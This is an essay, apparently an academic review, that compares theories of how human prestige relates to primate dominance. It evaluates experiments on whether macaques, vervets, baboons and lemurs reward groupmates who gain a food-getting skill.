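Researchers could also follow animals that lose rank. *Whither dominance?* (Altschul, 2024) describes how male chimpanzees rise in rank and then fall as they age and can no longer win fights. If others groomed a former alpha out of fear or in return for his support, they should stop once he can no longer hurt or support them. But if they valued his other abilities, such as knowing where to find fruit, some of them should keep seeking him out. Researchers would first have to rule out old friendship as the reason.

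Group travel is another hint that primates may follow ability. Vermande and Sterck point out that a monkey can lead its group without forcing others to follow, and that groups don't always follow their dominant members. Older female bonobos are especially likely to start a move, and Altschul presumes that they know more. But followers may only want to stay with the group, and the leader's choice may not suit them. For example, an alpha male chimpanzee may take his group to a patch of food that he can keep for himself. Altschul concludes that nobody has yet identified prestige, in the sense of freely given deference, in apes.

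### High rank without ability

Chapais's first claim, that dominance is a competence, also has a problem, because some animals reach high rank without being especially good at anything. Female chimpanzees join the hierarchy near the bottom and move up as older females die, and a male bonobo's rank depends heavily on his mother's. Chen Zeng and colleagues list age, time in the group and inheritance among the conventions that can determine rank.

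A female chimpanzee may reach high rank by outliving her rivals, without being more capable than they were. If others groom her as much as they would a female who had won her rank by fighting, they are responding to her rank rather than her skill. Chapais could count patience, or a talent for keeping the support of useful relatives, as competence. But if competence means whatever raises an animal's rank, the claim that all status comes from competence is true by definition and doesn't explain why others feel drawn to high rank.

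This problem is less damaging to the rest of his argument. Monkeys may not be able to tell how a groupmate got her rank, and a high-ranking female can be a valuable ally regardless. Natural selection could therefore have favoured an attraction to high rank itself. That attraction would still be a plausible ancestor of human admiration, though it would be wrong to call it "attraction to competence".

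### Respect and contempt

In *Dominance as a competence domain*, Chapais (2017) extends his argument to emotions. He proposes that subordinate primates feel a "protorespect" for high-ranking ones, and that human respect for prestigious people descends from it. As before, he reasons that dominance is a field of competence like any other, so high-ranking primates already have an early form of prestige.

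Chapais also suggests that dominant primates show "protocontempt" towards those below them. If humans inherited this too, leaders would be inclined to look down on their followers even when the followers had chosen them freely. He adds that how openly leaders express contempt depends on their social and ecological circumstances.

This is the only part of his account that makes a clear claim about how high-status individuals feel, and the human evidence seems to be against it. Prestigious people tend to be humble, and Chen Zeng and colleagues report that in Western samples prestige is associated with pride in real accomplishments and dominance with arrogance. But they also think that egalitarian norms may have forced prestigious hunter-gatherers to be generous. People might therefore learn to hide contempt they still feel. An observer would have trouble telling a humble expert from one who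 had learned to act humbly, so the proposal is hard to test by watching behavior. A better test might be to study prestigious people whose followers can't answer back or leave.

### The reply of Chen Zeng, Cheng and Henrich

In their 2022 review, Chen Zeng and colleagues argue that coercion remains a separate route to status in humans. They list Chapais among researchers who think human status has diverged so far from that of other great apes that coercion plays little or no part in it. This description fits him poorly because he argues for continuity and treats coercion as one of the two parts of primate dominance. Even so, much of their evidence bears on his claim that there is only one route to status.

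Among the Tsimane, larger and stronger men are more likely to get their way in disputes, but they don't receive more respect for it, which they would if dominance always brought prestige. Chapais could point out that these men also have more social support, which is roughly what he would expect if strength attracts allies. People's ratings of one another's dominance and prestige are harder for him to explain. The two were almost unrelated among university athletes, which is typical. Across several studies that Chen Zeng and colleagues cite, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. Children learn the difference early. British and Chinese five-year-olds already tended to link prestige with being liked and dominance with being feared, though they sometimes confused the two. Ten-year-olds almost never did.

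Another study favours Chapais's view. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation*, asked what makes people grant status in established groups around the world. The ability to provide benefits explained most of the differences in status, and the ability to harm added little or nothing once they accounted for benefits. Chen Zeng and colleagues object that the questionnaire's words for status already suggested prestige, and that some translations used words for "reputation" or "prestige". The two abilities were also so closely correlated in the data that their effects were difficult to separate. When researchers reanalysed the data to address this, they found that dominance did matter, though less than prestige.

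Chen Zeng and colleagues come close to agreeing with Chapais when they accept that a trait that makes someone threatening can also be a valued ability. For example, a strong man may be useful to his group because he can punish freeloaders or help in conflicts with other groups. Chapais would call this competence, and Chen Zeng and colleagues would say that the man has both dominance and prestige, but both sides would expect him to behave the same way.

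Much of this part of the dispute is therefore about the word "competence". Chapais uses it for any ability that others depend on, including the ability to win fights, while Henrich and Gil-White mean skills and knowledge that an admirer could learn. Even among defenders of two routes, the definition has varied. In a manuscript version of the review by Chen Zeng and colleagues, prestige arises from "competence or benefit-generation ability", which would include the protection that a powerful monkey gives its friends. In the published version, it arises from information "or other non-rival goods". This leaves out most protection, because a monkey defending one friend can't defend another elsewhere at the same time.

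There is a good reason to define prestige narrowly, by the information a person offers, because this keeps it clearly apart from dominance. If prestige can come from benefits of any kind, someone who threatens to withhold a benefit begins to look much like someone who threatens harm. But the narrower definition doesn't establish whether people's feelings for a teacher and a monkey's feelings for a powerful ally have a common origin.

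Even if both sides agree on their terms, the question of whether human prestige grew out of primate status remains. The 2022 review does not discuss proto-prestige, but it accepts continuity for dominance. It treats the human pride display as homologous with the bluff display of chimpanzees, and suggests that apes and humans share some of the ways they pay attention to rank. Chapais proposes a similar inheritance for admiration. His evidence from grooming makes it likely that attraction to high-ranking groupmates is old, since it appears in many species of monkey. To show that human admiration descends from this attraction, researchers would need more specific similarities, such as shared emotional responses or brain systems. The low correlation between dominance and prestige in people today is compatible with both theories, because two responses can share an ancestor and still become distinct.

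Chapais grants that competence became separate from coercive rank only in humans, when culture created fields in which someone could excel without being able to threaten anyone. This brings him closer to Henrich and Gil-White than his slogan about one way to the top suggests. All three regard deference to a harmless expert as a new behaviour, but they disagree about whether the attraction behind it is new. Chapais's concession also makes proto-prestige difficult to detect, because if the ablest animals were always the most powerful, a monkey would fear and admire the same few individuals. A low-ranking monkey that gained followers through skill alone would be stronger evidence of continuity than Chapais's theory requires.

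## Two further accounts: deference as payment for benefits, and deference as a learned habit

An animal has leverage over its groupmates if it has something they want and can't take, such as fertility or knowledge of where to find water in a drought. On one account of prestige, human experts owe their standing to the same kind of power. Individuals defer to whoever can give them food, protection, allies or knowledge. The exchange would then be much older than humans, and knowledge would be one more benefit that earns deference. On another account, which doesn't require an evolved response to expertise, people learn whom to copy and admire much as they learn which shops sell good bread.

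### Leverage

Primatologists use the idea of leverage to explain why a weaker animal sometimes gets its way. Judith Hand, in *Resolution of Social Conflicts* (1986), defined dominance as consistently winning when two animals' wishes conflict, whatever tactic the winner uses. This definition is wider than the usual one, since it allows an animal to be dominant without frightening anyone. The primatologist Rebecca Lewis, who wrote about leverage in 2002, separated force from other sources of power. In her scheme, as *Drivers of female power in bonobos* summarises it, an animal's power depends on both its fighting ability, including the allies it can call on, and its leverage, which can come from control over mating or from special knowledge.

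A male that could easily drive a fertile female away from a fruit tree may let her feed because he hopes to mate with her and needs her cooperation. An observer would see a stronger animal giving way to a weaker one, although the male neither fears nor admires her. Her leverage lasts only while she is fertile. An animal that knows where to find water also has leverage, which lasts until the others learn the location.

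### Biological markets

Leverage explains why a weak animal gets anything, but not how much it gets. Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological markets*, use supply and demand to address that question. Their model applies when nobody can take a good without its owner's consent and rivals compete by offering more instead of fighting.

They illustrate it with two invented animals. A "boa constructor" builds a nest in the desert and guards it against egg thieves. A "shadowbird" lays her eggs in the same nest and shades it with her tail. The boa raises two young without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. A nesting bird would raise six young if her tail were no burden, but a short tail reduces that by the equivalent of one egg and a long tail by three.

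If only one bird applies, the boa does best to accept her however long her tail is, so the bird grows a short tail and raises five young instead of three. If two birds apply, the boa can choose the one with the longer tail. Two short-tailed birds each have an even chance of getting the nest, so each can expect 6/2 − 1 = 2. A bird that grows a long tail while her rival's is short is sure of the nest and gets 6 − 3 = 3. Her rival then does better with a long tail as well, because she can expect 0 instead of −1. Both birds end up with long tails and expect to gain nothing, while the boa raises six young. The boa does better only because there is a second bird, not because she has become stronger or threatened anyone.

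An expert with several would-be apprentices can take the most helpful one hunting, so the others have to offer more. The same reasoning applies to someone with meat or protection to give. Male chimpanzees seem to respond to supply and demand even when there is nothing to learn. *Supply and demand predict male grooming of swollen females in captive chimpanzees* reports three years of observations of males grooming females with sexual swellings, which are a sign of fertility.

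Under the market model, people should defer less to an expert when a second one becomes available, even if the first still knows just as much. Henrich and Gil-White expect this too, because in their theory experts compete for followers by being pleasant to them. A fall in deference would be evidence of a market, but it wouldn't show whether people were deferring in exchange for knowledge or for something else.

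Noë and Hammerstein also find that the outcome depends on how hard it is to compare offers. When comparison is hard, a second stable outcome is possible, in which the choosing side stops being selective and the other side offers little. Comparison should be easy in a small camp, where an expert can see who helps him and who doesn't.

The model leaves out cheating, which Noë and Hammerstein think is unimportant when a partner can't withdraw or change an offer. For example, a bird can't shorten her tail once the boa has let her in. Because a follower can stop praising an expert as soon as the follower has learned enough, a theory of human deference has to account for cheating.

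### Paying leaders with prestige

*The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity* (Price and Van Vugt, 2014) explains human leadership with a service-for-prestige theory, in which cheating is central. The paper begins with cases in which nobody needs to reward a leader. If two animals are safer visiting a waterhole together and only one cares which waterhole they visit, that animal can set off and the other does best to follow.

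Other kinds of leadership involve danger or hard effort. A war leader risks his life, and hunters in the Kalahari may chase an animal for three to six hours, over 20 to 35 km, before sharing the meat with the whole camp. Price and Van Vugt propose that people took on such work because followers gave them prestige in return, which brought them help, resources and mates. This account explains why people seek prestige as well as why they grant it.

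Among the Tsimane, the most prestigious men didn't receive more shared food in the short term, but they were more likely to get labour, food and cash when crops failed. This fits the idea of a long-running exchange in which repayment can come late. Durkee and colleagues' finding that the ability to provide benefits explained most differences in status also fits the idea of exchange.

In Henrich and Gil-White's theory, an apprentice defers in exchange for a private benefit, his own place beside the expert. A war leader provides a public good, because he protects the people who ignore him as well as those who honour him. Suppose each follower gains 10 from his protection and loses 2 by honouring him. Those who honour him gain 8 overall and those who don't gain 10, so each person does better by leaving the honouring to others. If everyone does this, the leader has no reason to keep taking risks.

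Price and Van Vugt therefore predict that followers will resent, punish or exclude those who show a useful leader no respect. They believe that no other theory makes this prediction. Under the learning theory, apprentices have little reason to mind if a rival is rude to the expert, since that leaves them more of the expert's time. But punishing someone also takes effort or risk, and each follower would again prefer to leave it to someone else. Price and Van Vugt acknowledge that many evolutionary researchers doubt whether direct exchange can explain cooperation in groups.

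They also predict when prestige will turn into dominance. A leader has to provide benefits as long as his followers can leave or depose him. If they can't, he may be able to keep his position more easily by force. Nomadic hunter-gatherers can move to another camp, and they seldom tolerate domineering leaders. On the Pacific Northwest Coast of America, people lived in settled villages of 500 to 800, and chiefs controlled access to the salmon runs. Slaves made up 7 to 15% of a typical community there. This pattern fits the prediction, although the societies also differed in wealth and population density.

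The service-for-prestige theory offers only limited support for the idea that deference has always been payment for benefits. Price and Van Vugt think exchange between a leader and a whole group requires social abilities that are uniquely sophisticated in humans, and they don't claim that this exchange occurs in other species. They also accept that people often grant prestige to experts in return for private benefits. Both kinds of human exchange could have developed from an older trade between pairs of animals, but their theory doesn't require this.

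### Whether leverage is too broad a category

Lee and Yamamoto object that a fertile female's leverage isn't prestige, because nobody can learn fertility from her. They propose that researchers looking for prestige in animals should concentrate on things that can be passed on by social learning. Following Henrich and Gil-White, they argue that generosity doesn't by itself earn real deference, partly because some people will take the benefit and offer nothing back. In their account, generosity can promote prestige when it comes with valued expertise.

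This definition is a sensible guide to what to measure. Without some such limit, a male grooming a fertile female would count as evidence for the evolution of human admiration. But we can't use the definition to choose between the theories. Someone who thinks deference is payment for benefits could accept it and say that prestige is the kind of leverage that comes from knowledge. The disagreement would then be about whether people respond to a knowledgeable person in a special way, or just as they would to anyone whose help they need.

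Henrich and Gil-White give two reasons to think deference is a special response. They argue that a theory based on material goods struggles to explain why people keep deferring to someone who no longer provides any, and why they copy that person's opinions. The philosopher of science Azita Chellappoo (2020), in *Rethinking prestige bias*, is otherwise critical of their theory but thinks they may be right about this.

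The exchange account has a possible explanation for why respect outlasts a leader's usefulness. If people stopped honouring leaders who were no longer useful, the next leader would have less reason to take risks, so a group could benefit from honouring its retired hunters and warriors. Lasting respect is also a problem for the learning theory, because a pupil who has caught up with his teacher has nothing more to learn by deferring to him. The exchange account has more trouble explaining copied opinions, because a person may agree with a patron aloud to please him but has no obvious reason to adopt the patron's beliefs in private.

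### How people might learn whom to copy

Theories of exchange and theories of expert-seeking both usually assume that natural selection shaped how people respond to those they need. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has questioned the similar assumption that it shaped how people copy others. In *Blackboxing* (2016), she observes that researchers have found many "social learning strategies", or rules for when and whom to copy, while deliberately leaving open how the mind carries them out. A child may consistently copy successful people without having inherited a rule for doing so.

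A girl could learn to copy prestigious people from the results of copying them. Suppose she starts with no expectation about people whom others watch closely, so she places a value of 0 on copying them. Each time copying such a person works, the value moves a fifth of the remaining distance towards 1. It rises to 0.2 after one success, 0.36 after two and about 0.89 after ten. Because she has learned about a feature that many people share, she will also be inclined to copy a stranger whom others watch closely. If such people begin to give her bad advice, the value will fall again. The ability to learn what leads to reward is enough to make her behave as if she had a built-in preference for prestigious models.

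*Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* presents evidence that a general mechanism of this type can account for important parts of a list of at least 26 proposed strategies, including copying successful people and copying the majority. *Social learning through associative processes* reaches a similar conclusion from a computational model. Both papers challenge the idea that each strategy needs its own inherited rule.

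Heyes distinguishes this kind of learning from conscious reasoning about who knows what. According to *Development of strategic social information seeking*, she attributes most selective copying, in people and animals alike, to general associative learning or to biases produced by natural selection. People also use some rules that they can state and justify, such as "copy the boat builder with the largest fleet", an example Chellappoo takes from Heyes's 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*. Heyes thinks people probably pass these rules on through teaching and socialisation, and that these rules are what allow human culture to accumulate.

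The developmental evidence is consistent with her view. *Children transition from simple associations to explicitly reasoned social learning strategies* places the change between the ages of four and eight. In other species, both recent and early experience predict how much individuals rely on information from others, according to Reader (2016) in *Animal social learning*. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports a cultural difference in how often people learn from others and suggests that people may acquire their learning strategies socially.

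The account suggests that selective copying depends on deliberate thought. If so, people should copy less selectively when another task occupies their minds, but *Limited evidence for executive function load impairing selective copying* reports little sign of this. Selective copying may require less deliberate thought than the account suggests, although the extra task may not have been demanding enough to interfere.

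All this research concerns copying, but a theory of prestige must also explain deference. Learning could produce deference too. A boy who finds that an expert answers his questions more readily after a compliment will compliment the expert more often. It is less clear that learning alone would make him admire the expert, or make him enjoy being admired when he becomes an expert himself.

### Chellappoo's critique of prestige bias

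Chellappoo makes a different argument against an evolved bias towards copying prestigious people. She compares it with the ordinary assumption that people reason about how to achieve their goals. If the bias is automatic, it should make people copy prestigious individuals even where prestige is a poor guide to skill. If people rely on prestige only where it is useful, and can say why, ordinary reasoning explains their behaviour without the bias.

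Chellappoo's main example is a study by Henrich and Henrich in Fiji, where some fish carry toxins that are especially dangerous to unborn babies. Pregnant women learn which species to avoid from female relatives and from respected "wise women", which Henrich and Henrich interpret as prestige-biased learning. Chellappoo imagines a pregnant woman in Cambridge who asks her mother and her doctor, reads the health service's website and gives up soft cheese. Few people would explain her behaviour by a special bias, since she wants a healthy baby and asks people who are likely to know. Chellappoo sees no reason to explain the Fijian women's behaviour differently.

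She also objects to how experimenters measure prestige. Atkisson and colleagues asked people to design arrowheads on a computer and told them how long four others had spent examining each design. Participants preferred designs that others had examined for longer, but they never saw the makers or deferred to anyone. Acerbi and Tehrani used something closer to ordinary prestige by attributing quotations to famous or unknown people, and found no significant preference for the quotations attributed to famous people.

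Evidence that prestige carries over from one field to another is also less consistent than Henrich, Chudek and Boyd's summary suggests. Chellappoo reports that in one of Chudek and colleagues' studies, children copied the choices of an adult whom bystanders had watched when she chose objects, but not when she chose food or drink. In another, the effect was significant only in the field where the children had seen bystanders watching her.

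In a study by Brand and Mesoudi, members of community groups chose a representative for a bonus task based on how well people had done on an earlier task, not on their prestige. This is only weak evidence against Henrich and Gil-White's theory, because in that theory prestige is mainly useful to people who can't judge skill directly. A better counterexample is the physicist Stephen Hawking, whom Henrich and Gil-White describe as prestigious. Millions of people admired him, but very few wanted to copy his work. Chellappoo suggests that his admirers simply valued intelligence and respected him for having so much of it.

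### The adaptationist reply

Defenders of an evolved bias can reply that a person's reasons for doing something are separate from the evolutionary history of those reasons. Someone who plans dinner is pursuing a goal, but the hunger behind it is still a product of natural selection. Similarly, the Cambridge woman's trust in her doctor, or a student's admiration for Hawking, could be how people experience an evolved disposition. Chellappoo considers this reply and answers that admiration might instead be a side effect of general intelligence. Her examples are compatible with either possibility, so they show that the adaptation is unproven but don't rule it out.

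Evidence that people copy the prestigious without good reason would help the adaptationists more. McGuigan found that children copied pointless actions more from high-status adults than from low-status ones, but Chudek and colleagues later found no such difference. Reddit users said that social influence had little effect on how they voted, yet an earlier experiment by Muchnik and colleagues found that giving an online comment one artificial upvote made further upvotes more likely. People seem unaware of this influence, though upvotes indicate popularity more than anyone's prestige. Learned habits can also be as automatic as inherited ones, so such results count against Chellappoo's reasoning agent but not against associative learning.

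A stronger argument against learning by results is that some results come too late to learn from. Henrich's example is cassava, a root that can contain dangerous amounts of cyanide. South American communities that depend on it process it over several days. The root stops tasting bitter before it is safe, and the poisoning is so slow that people would have trouble linking it to their food. A woman who skipped the last steps would save work and notice nothing wrong for a long time. She would therefore learn from experience to stop following the experts. An inherited tendency to trust them would protect her, but so would a general trust learned from tasks with quicker results, or pressure from her neighbours.

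The two sides may be closer than they seem. *Social learning through associative processes* allows that natural selection may have changed what individuals notice and find rewarding, without giving them new ways to learn. Dogs, for example, may have evolved to find social contact more interesting and rewarding than their wolf ancestors did. If people likewise evolved to enjoy the company of skilled individuals, they could learn whom to copy through ordinary learning. That enjoyment would still be an adaptation for prestige, so showing that people learn whom to copy doesn't by itself rule out such an adaptation.

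### Where the predictions differ

A useful test would be how people treat a rich man who feeds his village but has no skill worth learning. If they defer to him as they do to an expert, including by copying his opinions, that supports the exchange account. If they court him for his food but take no interest in his views, that supports the learning theory.

Brain evidence is harder to interpret, because a new adaptation may consist of an old circuit that responds to something new. A circuit shared by monkeys and humans would therefore not refute Henrich and Gil-White. But if a circuit found only in humans responded to skill before a child had any chance to learn that skill is valuable, that would be strong evidence against the learned-habit account.

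| Position | Skilled animals that others can't learn from | People who give benefits but no knowledge | Human-specific brain circuitry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New adaptation for learning** (Henrich and Gil-White) | No deference for the skill itself, though others may court the animal for food or protection | Thanks and loyalty, but little copying or lasting prestige | Some specialisation for granting prestige, possibly within older circuits |
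| **Extension of primate status** (Chapais) | Attraction if the skill goes with high rank or makes the animal a useful ally | Prestige, if the benefits come from an ability that others depend on | Little needed, because old responses to rank now apply to more kinds of skill |
| **Payment for benefits** (leverage, biological markets, service-for-prestige) | Deference while others benefit from the skill, rising and falling with supply and demand | Prestige, as long as others value the benefits and can't take them by force | None needed for simple exchange, though Price and Van Vugt expect human specialisations for exchange between leaders and groups |
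| **Learned habit** (Heyes, Chellappoo) | Approach if it has brought rewards before, fading after the rewards stop | Varies with what people have experienced, been taught or come to value | None dedicated to prestige, though natural selection may have adjusted what people notice and find rewarding |

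## Whether other primates reward skill with attention, grooming or rank

A monkey that is good at getting food may also be strong, old or well connected, so an observer can't easily tell which quality attracts its groupmates. Several teams have therefore given one animal a new skill and recorded whether the others groomed it more, sat closer to it or gave way to it. Three of the five experiments below used animals of low or middle rank, so fear is unlikely to explain any new interest in them.

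Other reasons for grooming a skilled animal are harder to rule out. Animals that share the food may groom it to get more, and animals that can learn the skill by watching may groom it to get a better view. The grooming would look like admiration only if neither reason applied, so it matters who ate the food and who could have learned the task.

### Macaques and vervets that fed their groups

In *Group Responses To Specially Skilled Individuals in a Macaca Fascicularis Group*, Stammbach (1988) studied a colony of long-tailed macaques that could all get food by pulling a single lever. He divided them into subgroups and trained eight lower-ranking members as specialists, one at a time, to pull three levers in the right order, which released food for the specialist and for others nearby. Each trial had a food phase, when the levers worked, and a social phase, when they didn't. During the social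 phase, he watched how the monkeys treated one another.

At first, high-ranking monkeys chased the specialist away from the food site. As the trials went on, they held back, and the specialist soon let them sit nearby. Some monkeys followed the specialist towards the levers or overtook it, which suggests they knew what it was about to do. They also groomed the specialists more and stayed closer to them in the social phase, when no food was coming.

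But only 7 of the 55 pairs of a specialist and a groupmate showed all the changes Stammbach had predicted. In most pairs where grooming or proximity changed, the increase corresponded to how much the groupmate had gained from the specialist. This looks more like an exchange for food than admiration, since a monkey that got little to eat could have admired the specialist just as much.

Fruteau, Voelkl and colleagues (2009), in *Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers*, tried something similar with two groups of free-ranging vervet monkeys in South Africa. They trained one low-ranking female in each group to open a container of apple pieces, which her whole group could eat. She only had to touch the lid, and a researcher then opened it by remote control (Yong 2009, *Monkeynomics*). The others could see the apple through a plastic mesh, but copying her worked only if the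 researchers chose to open the container for them too.

Before the experiment, these females groomed others much more than others groomed them. Once they began to provide apple, the balance reversed. The researchers then introduced a second container and trained another low-ranking female in each group to open it. The second provider received more grooming, and the first lost part of what she had gained. Noë, who supervised the work, writes on his project page *Vervet monkeys* that the first provider's grooming ratio fell about halfway back to its starting level.

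The first provider was as skilled as before, so a fixed admiration for her ability can't explain the fall. Competition between providers can explain it, as the biological-market model predicts. However, the researchers had also divided the apple between the two containers, so the group now got less food each time the first female opened hers. The smaller helping might also have contributed to the fall, but either way the monkeys were responding to what she could give them.

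The females could also influence monkeys that outranked them. According to *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads*, a parrot study inspired by the vervet work, the females wouldn't open a container while any higher-ranking groupmate was near it. The higher-ranking monkeys learned one by one, starting with the highest, to wait about 10 metres away. This gave the females leverage of the kind Lewis described, because the higher-ranking monkeys couldn't force them to open the container. It did not make the females dominant, since the others could still take most of the food once the container was open.

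### Whether dominance rank moved

Neither Stammbach's abstract nor that of Fruteau and colleagues mentions a change in rank. Blersch, Vandeleest and colleagues (2024), in *What you have, not who you know*, measured changes in rank directly in a captive group of 169 rhesus macaques in California. They trained a mid-ranking female to pull a dummy lever on a feeder once a day, and a researcher opened the feeder by remote control. The team compared four weeks of this with the four weeks before.

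The female ranked 43rd of 83 adults in both periods. She received more grooming in the second, with 22 recorded bouts, up from 12, and gave less. The difference between grooming received and given rose from 4 to 18, while the group average stayed near zero. But the result is only just significant (p = 0.048), and only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of a change in the other direction.

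After she gained her new ability, recorded attacks on her rose from 10 to 36, and a larger share came from monkeys that outranked her. Blersch and colleagues suggest that these monkeys were defending the hierarchy against an animal that had gained influence, though they may simply have been fighting over the food. She also received seven peaceful bared-teeth displays, a signal of submission, compared with none before. The researchers take these to mean that lower-ranking monkeys saw her as more powerful.

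If so, control of the food brought her some deference but no higher place in the hierarchy. We'd expect this if dominance depends on who yields in most encounters, because opening a box once a day doesn't help a monkey win those encounters. But rank might take longer than four weeks to change. And with only one provider, something else in her life could have caused the changes.

### Guinea baboons before, during and after a food box

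A female monkey may groom a good provider only because she has learned that food appears when he is around, or because she has concluded that he is good at finding food and will be worth knowing in future. O'Hearn, Beckmann and colleagues (2025), in *Increased female competition for males with enhanced foraging skills in Guinea baboons*, call the first response outcome-based and the second competence-based.

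A primate could credit a skilled individual with narrow or broad competence. A baboon that sees a male open a palm nut might expect him to be good at opening palm nuts, at foraging in general, or at everything, including fighting. An outcome-based response doesn't require the baboon to judge his competence. It can develop through the associative learning that Heyes describes, and it should fade when the rewards stop.

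Guinea baboons suit this test because they tolerate one another at food, and rank and kinship have little effect on their relationships. They live in units of one breeding male, one or more females and their young, and several units form a party. The team studied one group of 47 baboons at Nuremberg Zoo and two wild parties in Senegal's Niokolo-Koba National Park. They trained three males at the zoo, three in one wild party and one in the other, then chose one specialist for each group. All three specialists were breeding males in their prime, with three to five females in their units.

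The specialist had to pull a lever on a box of peanuts. At the zoo, each successful pull gave him three peanuts and gave the baboons around him 12. In the wild, each of the first nine pulls released about 100 grams, and the tenth released another 1.3 kilograms in a heap that others could eat after he had left. The researchers could lock the lever so that no other animal could work the box.

The box was available for 10 working days at the zoo and 15 days in the wild. The researchers also observed the specialists for 10 or 12 days before this period and the same number of days afterwards. They recorded grooming and fighting at times of day when the baboons were not at the box, so an increase couldn't come simply from baboons crowding round the peanuts.

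Females in the specialist's unit competed for him. In the researchers' statistical model, an extra hour of eating peanuts from the box raised a female's grooming of the specialist from 1.6% to 17.7% of the time he was observed. A similar amount of extra feeding raised the rate at which females started fights within five metres of him from 0.11 to 0.39 an hour. About 60% of the fights were with other females in the unit. The fighting figures come only from the wild parties, because the team began recording fights after noticing more aggression at the zoo.

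Both effects disappeared within two weeks of the box's removal. The females that had eaten most and changed their behaviour most returned to normal fastest.

By contrast, baboons outside the unit did 42% of the eating but hardly groomed the specialist. Most were adult males from his own party. One male ate for almost three and a half hours, longer than any female in that party, yet groomed the specialist for only about four minutes in 203 hours of observation. Across the three groups, 43 baboons ate from the box, but only 13 did any appreciable grooming of the specialist, all females in his unit. The specialist gained no regular new grooming partners, and baboons that had eaten more did not approach him more often.

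O'Hearn and colleagues suggest that these males already had secure access through their long-standing bonds with him. A male who can feed beside his ally whenever food appears doesn't need to keep track of who produced it. The females had more reason to compete, because a breeding male also offers protection and help in fights, mostly to his closest companions.

The evidence that grooming changed is weaker than the size of the change suggests. Most of the change came from one or two females in each unit who were already the male's closest companions. The paper also reports p = 0.019 for the main test on grooming, but the test result printed beside it (5.43 with two degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p of about 0.07, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The figures for fighting are consistent with each other and give p = 0.022.

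### What the baboons' loss of interest shows

O'Hearn and colleagues favour the outcome-based explanation for two reasons. First, if the females had come to see the male as a capable forager, they should have kept grooming him after the box disappeared, at least until they had reason to change their minds. Second, the females that ate most changed their behaviour most. A baboon can judge another's skill by watching, without eating anything, so a judgement of competence should have depended less on how much each female ate.

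They also ruled out the simpler explanation that well-fed baboons have more spare time for grooming. Among 64 adults in the wild parties, those that ate more from the box did not groom others more.

O'Hearn and colleagues acknowledge that the same pattern would appear if females credited the male only with skill at that particular box and lost interest when there was no box to work. The experiment therefore counts most clearly against a general halo effect, in which success at one task makes an animal seem capable at everything.

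Grooming also doesn't show whether a female believed the male was a skilled forager. She might still have thought so but groomed him less because he had nothing extra to offer. A better test of belief would introduce a different food box after the grooming had faded and record whether the females went to the former specialist before he had opened it.

The experiment also can't show whether baboons would offer grooming or deference in exchange for knowledge. Because the lever didn't work for anyone else, watching the specialist closely couldn't help another baboon get food. Henrich and Gil-White's theory doesn't predict deference in that situation, so the females' loss of interest doesn't count against it. Their earlier grooming is better evidence for the exchange account.

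Chimpanzees may give more credit for skill than the baboons did. O'Hearn and colleagues cite an experiment by Keupp and Herrmann in which captive chimpanzees chose partners for a joint task. The chimpanzees seemed to expect a groupmate that had shown a skill to show it again at the same task, which is the narrowest form of credit for competence. But the two experiments used different tasks, and choosing a useful partner is different from deferring to one.

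### Lemurs whose new popularity lasted

Ipek Kulahci and colleagues designed an experiment in which ring-tailed lemurs could learn a skill from each other and had little food to share. The Wildlife Society's *On Georgia island clever lemurs get all the attention* reports that they studied 38 lemurs in two groups on St Catherine's Island, off the US state of Georgia. They gave each group a transparent box containing a single grape, which a lemur could reach by pulling open a drawer. Nobody trained the lemurs. In each group, a juvenile solved the problem first, and several others succeeded after watching.

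The researchers compared the lemurs' networks of friendly contact before and after the task. Lemurs that others had often watched solving it received more grooming and other friendly behaviour than before. They didn't groom others more in return, although grooming between primates is usually mutual. According to Princeton University's *Lessons from lemurs* (2018), the increase continued after the researchers took the box away.

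Because the reward was a single grape, the lemur that opened the drawer was more likely to eat it. Grooming in exchange for food is therefore a less likely explanation than it was for the macaques, vervets and baboons. Kulahci suggests that lemurs may stay close to successful groupmates because this gives them more chances to learn. This is close to the exchange Henrich and Gil-White describe, with grooming in place of praise and gifts. If Kulahci is right, that would count against their claim that only humans have prestige, but not against their explanation of why prestige evolved.

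Lemurs may instead have become used to sitting near the solvers at the box and stayed friendly afterwards. Or they may have come to associate solvers with grapes, even if they seldom got any. It would help to know who did the extra grooming. If it came mainly from lemurs that still couldn't open the drawer, the chance to learn would be a likely reason. Lemurs that could already open it had nothing more to learn about that box, though they might have expected the solver to know other useful things.

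The lasting increase may not contradict the baboon result. Blersch and colleagues note that the vervet and lemur studies tracked changes for only hours or days, whereas the baboons' extra grooming took up to two weeks to disappear. Animals could also associate a groupmate with food for a few days without recognizing its competence. A fair comparison would require researchers to follow each species for the same length of time after removing the box.

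The five experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Species | Could others use the skill? | Who got the food? | What happened when the food stopped? | Did dominance rank change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Long-tailed macaques** | Possibly, but only one monkey at a time had training | The specialist and others, especially high-ranking ones | Extra grooming continued in the social phase of each trial | The abstract mentions less chasing but no change in rank |
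| **Vervets** | No, because researchers controlled the lid | The whole group | Researchers measured grooming in the hour after each opening | The abstract mentions none, though higher-ranking monkeys learned to wait |
| **Rhesus macaques** | No, because researchers controlled the feeder | The group | The study ended with the feeding period | No |
| **Guinea baboons** | No, because the lever locked | The specialist and others nearby | Grooming and fighting returned to normal within two weeks | The study did not test this |
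| **Ring-tailed lemurs** | Yes, and several learned | Usually the lemur that opened the drawer | Friendly contact stayed above its earlier level | The study measured friendly contact, not rank |

In the three experiments where researchers controlled which animals could open the box, other animals also received food. In the lemur experiment, other lemurs could learn the skill but usually didn't get the grape, so it's hard to tell whether they behaved differently because of their species or because they had something to learn. Even if lemurs do reward knowledge and baboons don't, this wouldn't show that humans inherited the tendency, because lemurs are only distant relatives of humans and the two could have evolved it separately.

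These results also give Chapais only limited support. The low-ranking providers attracted grooming through an ability unrelated to force, but their groupmates were probably interested in the food rather than the ability. Heyes's learned-habit account fits the baboons' behavior well, because their interest grew with reward and faded without it.

### Which groupmates primates copy

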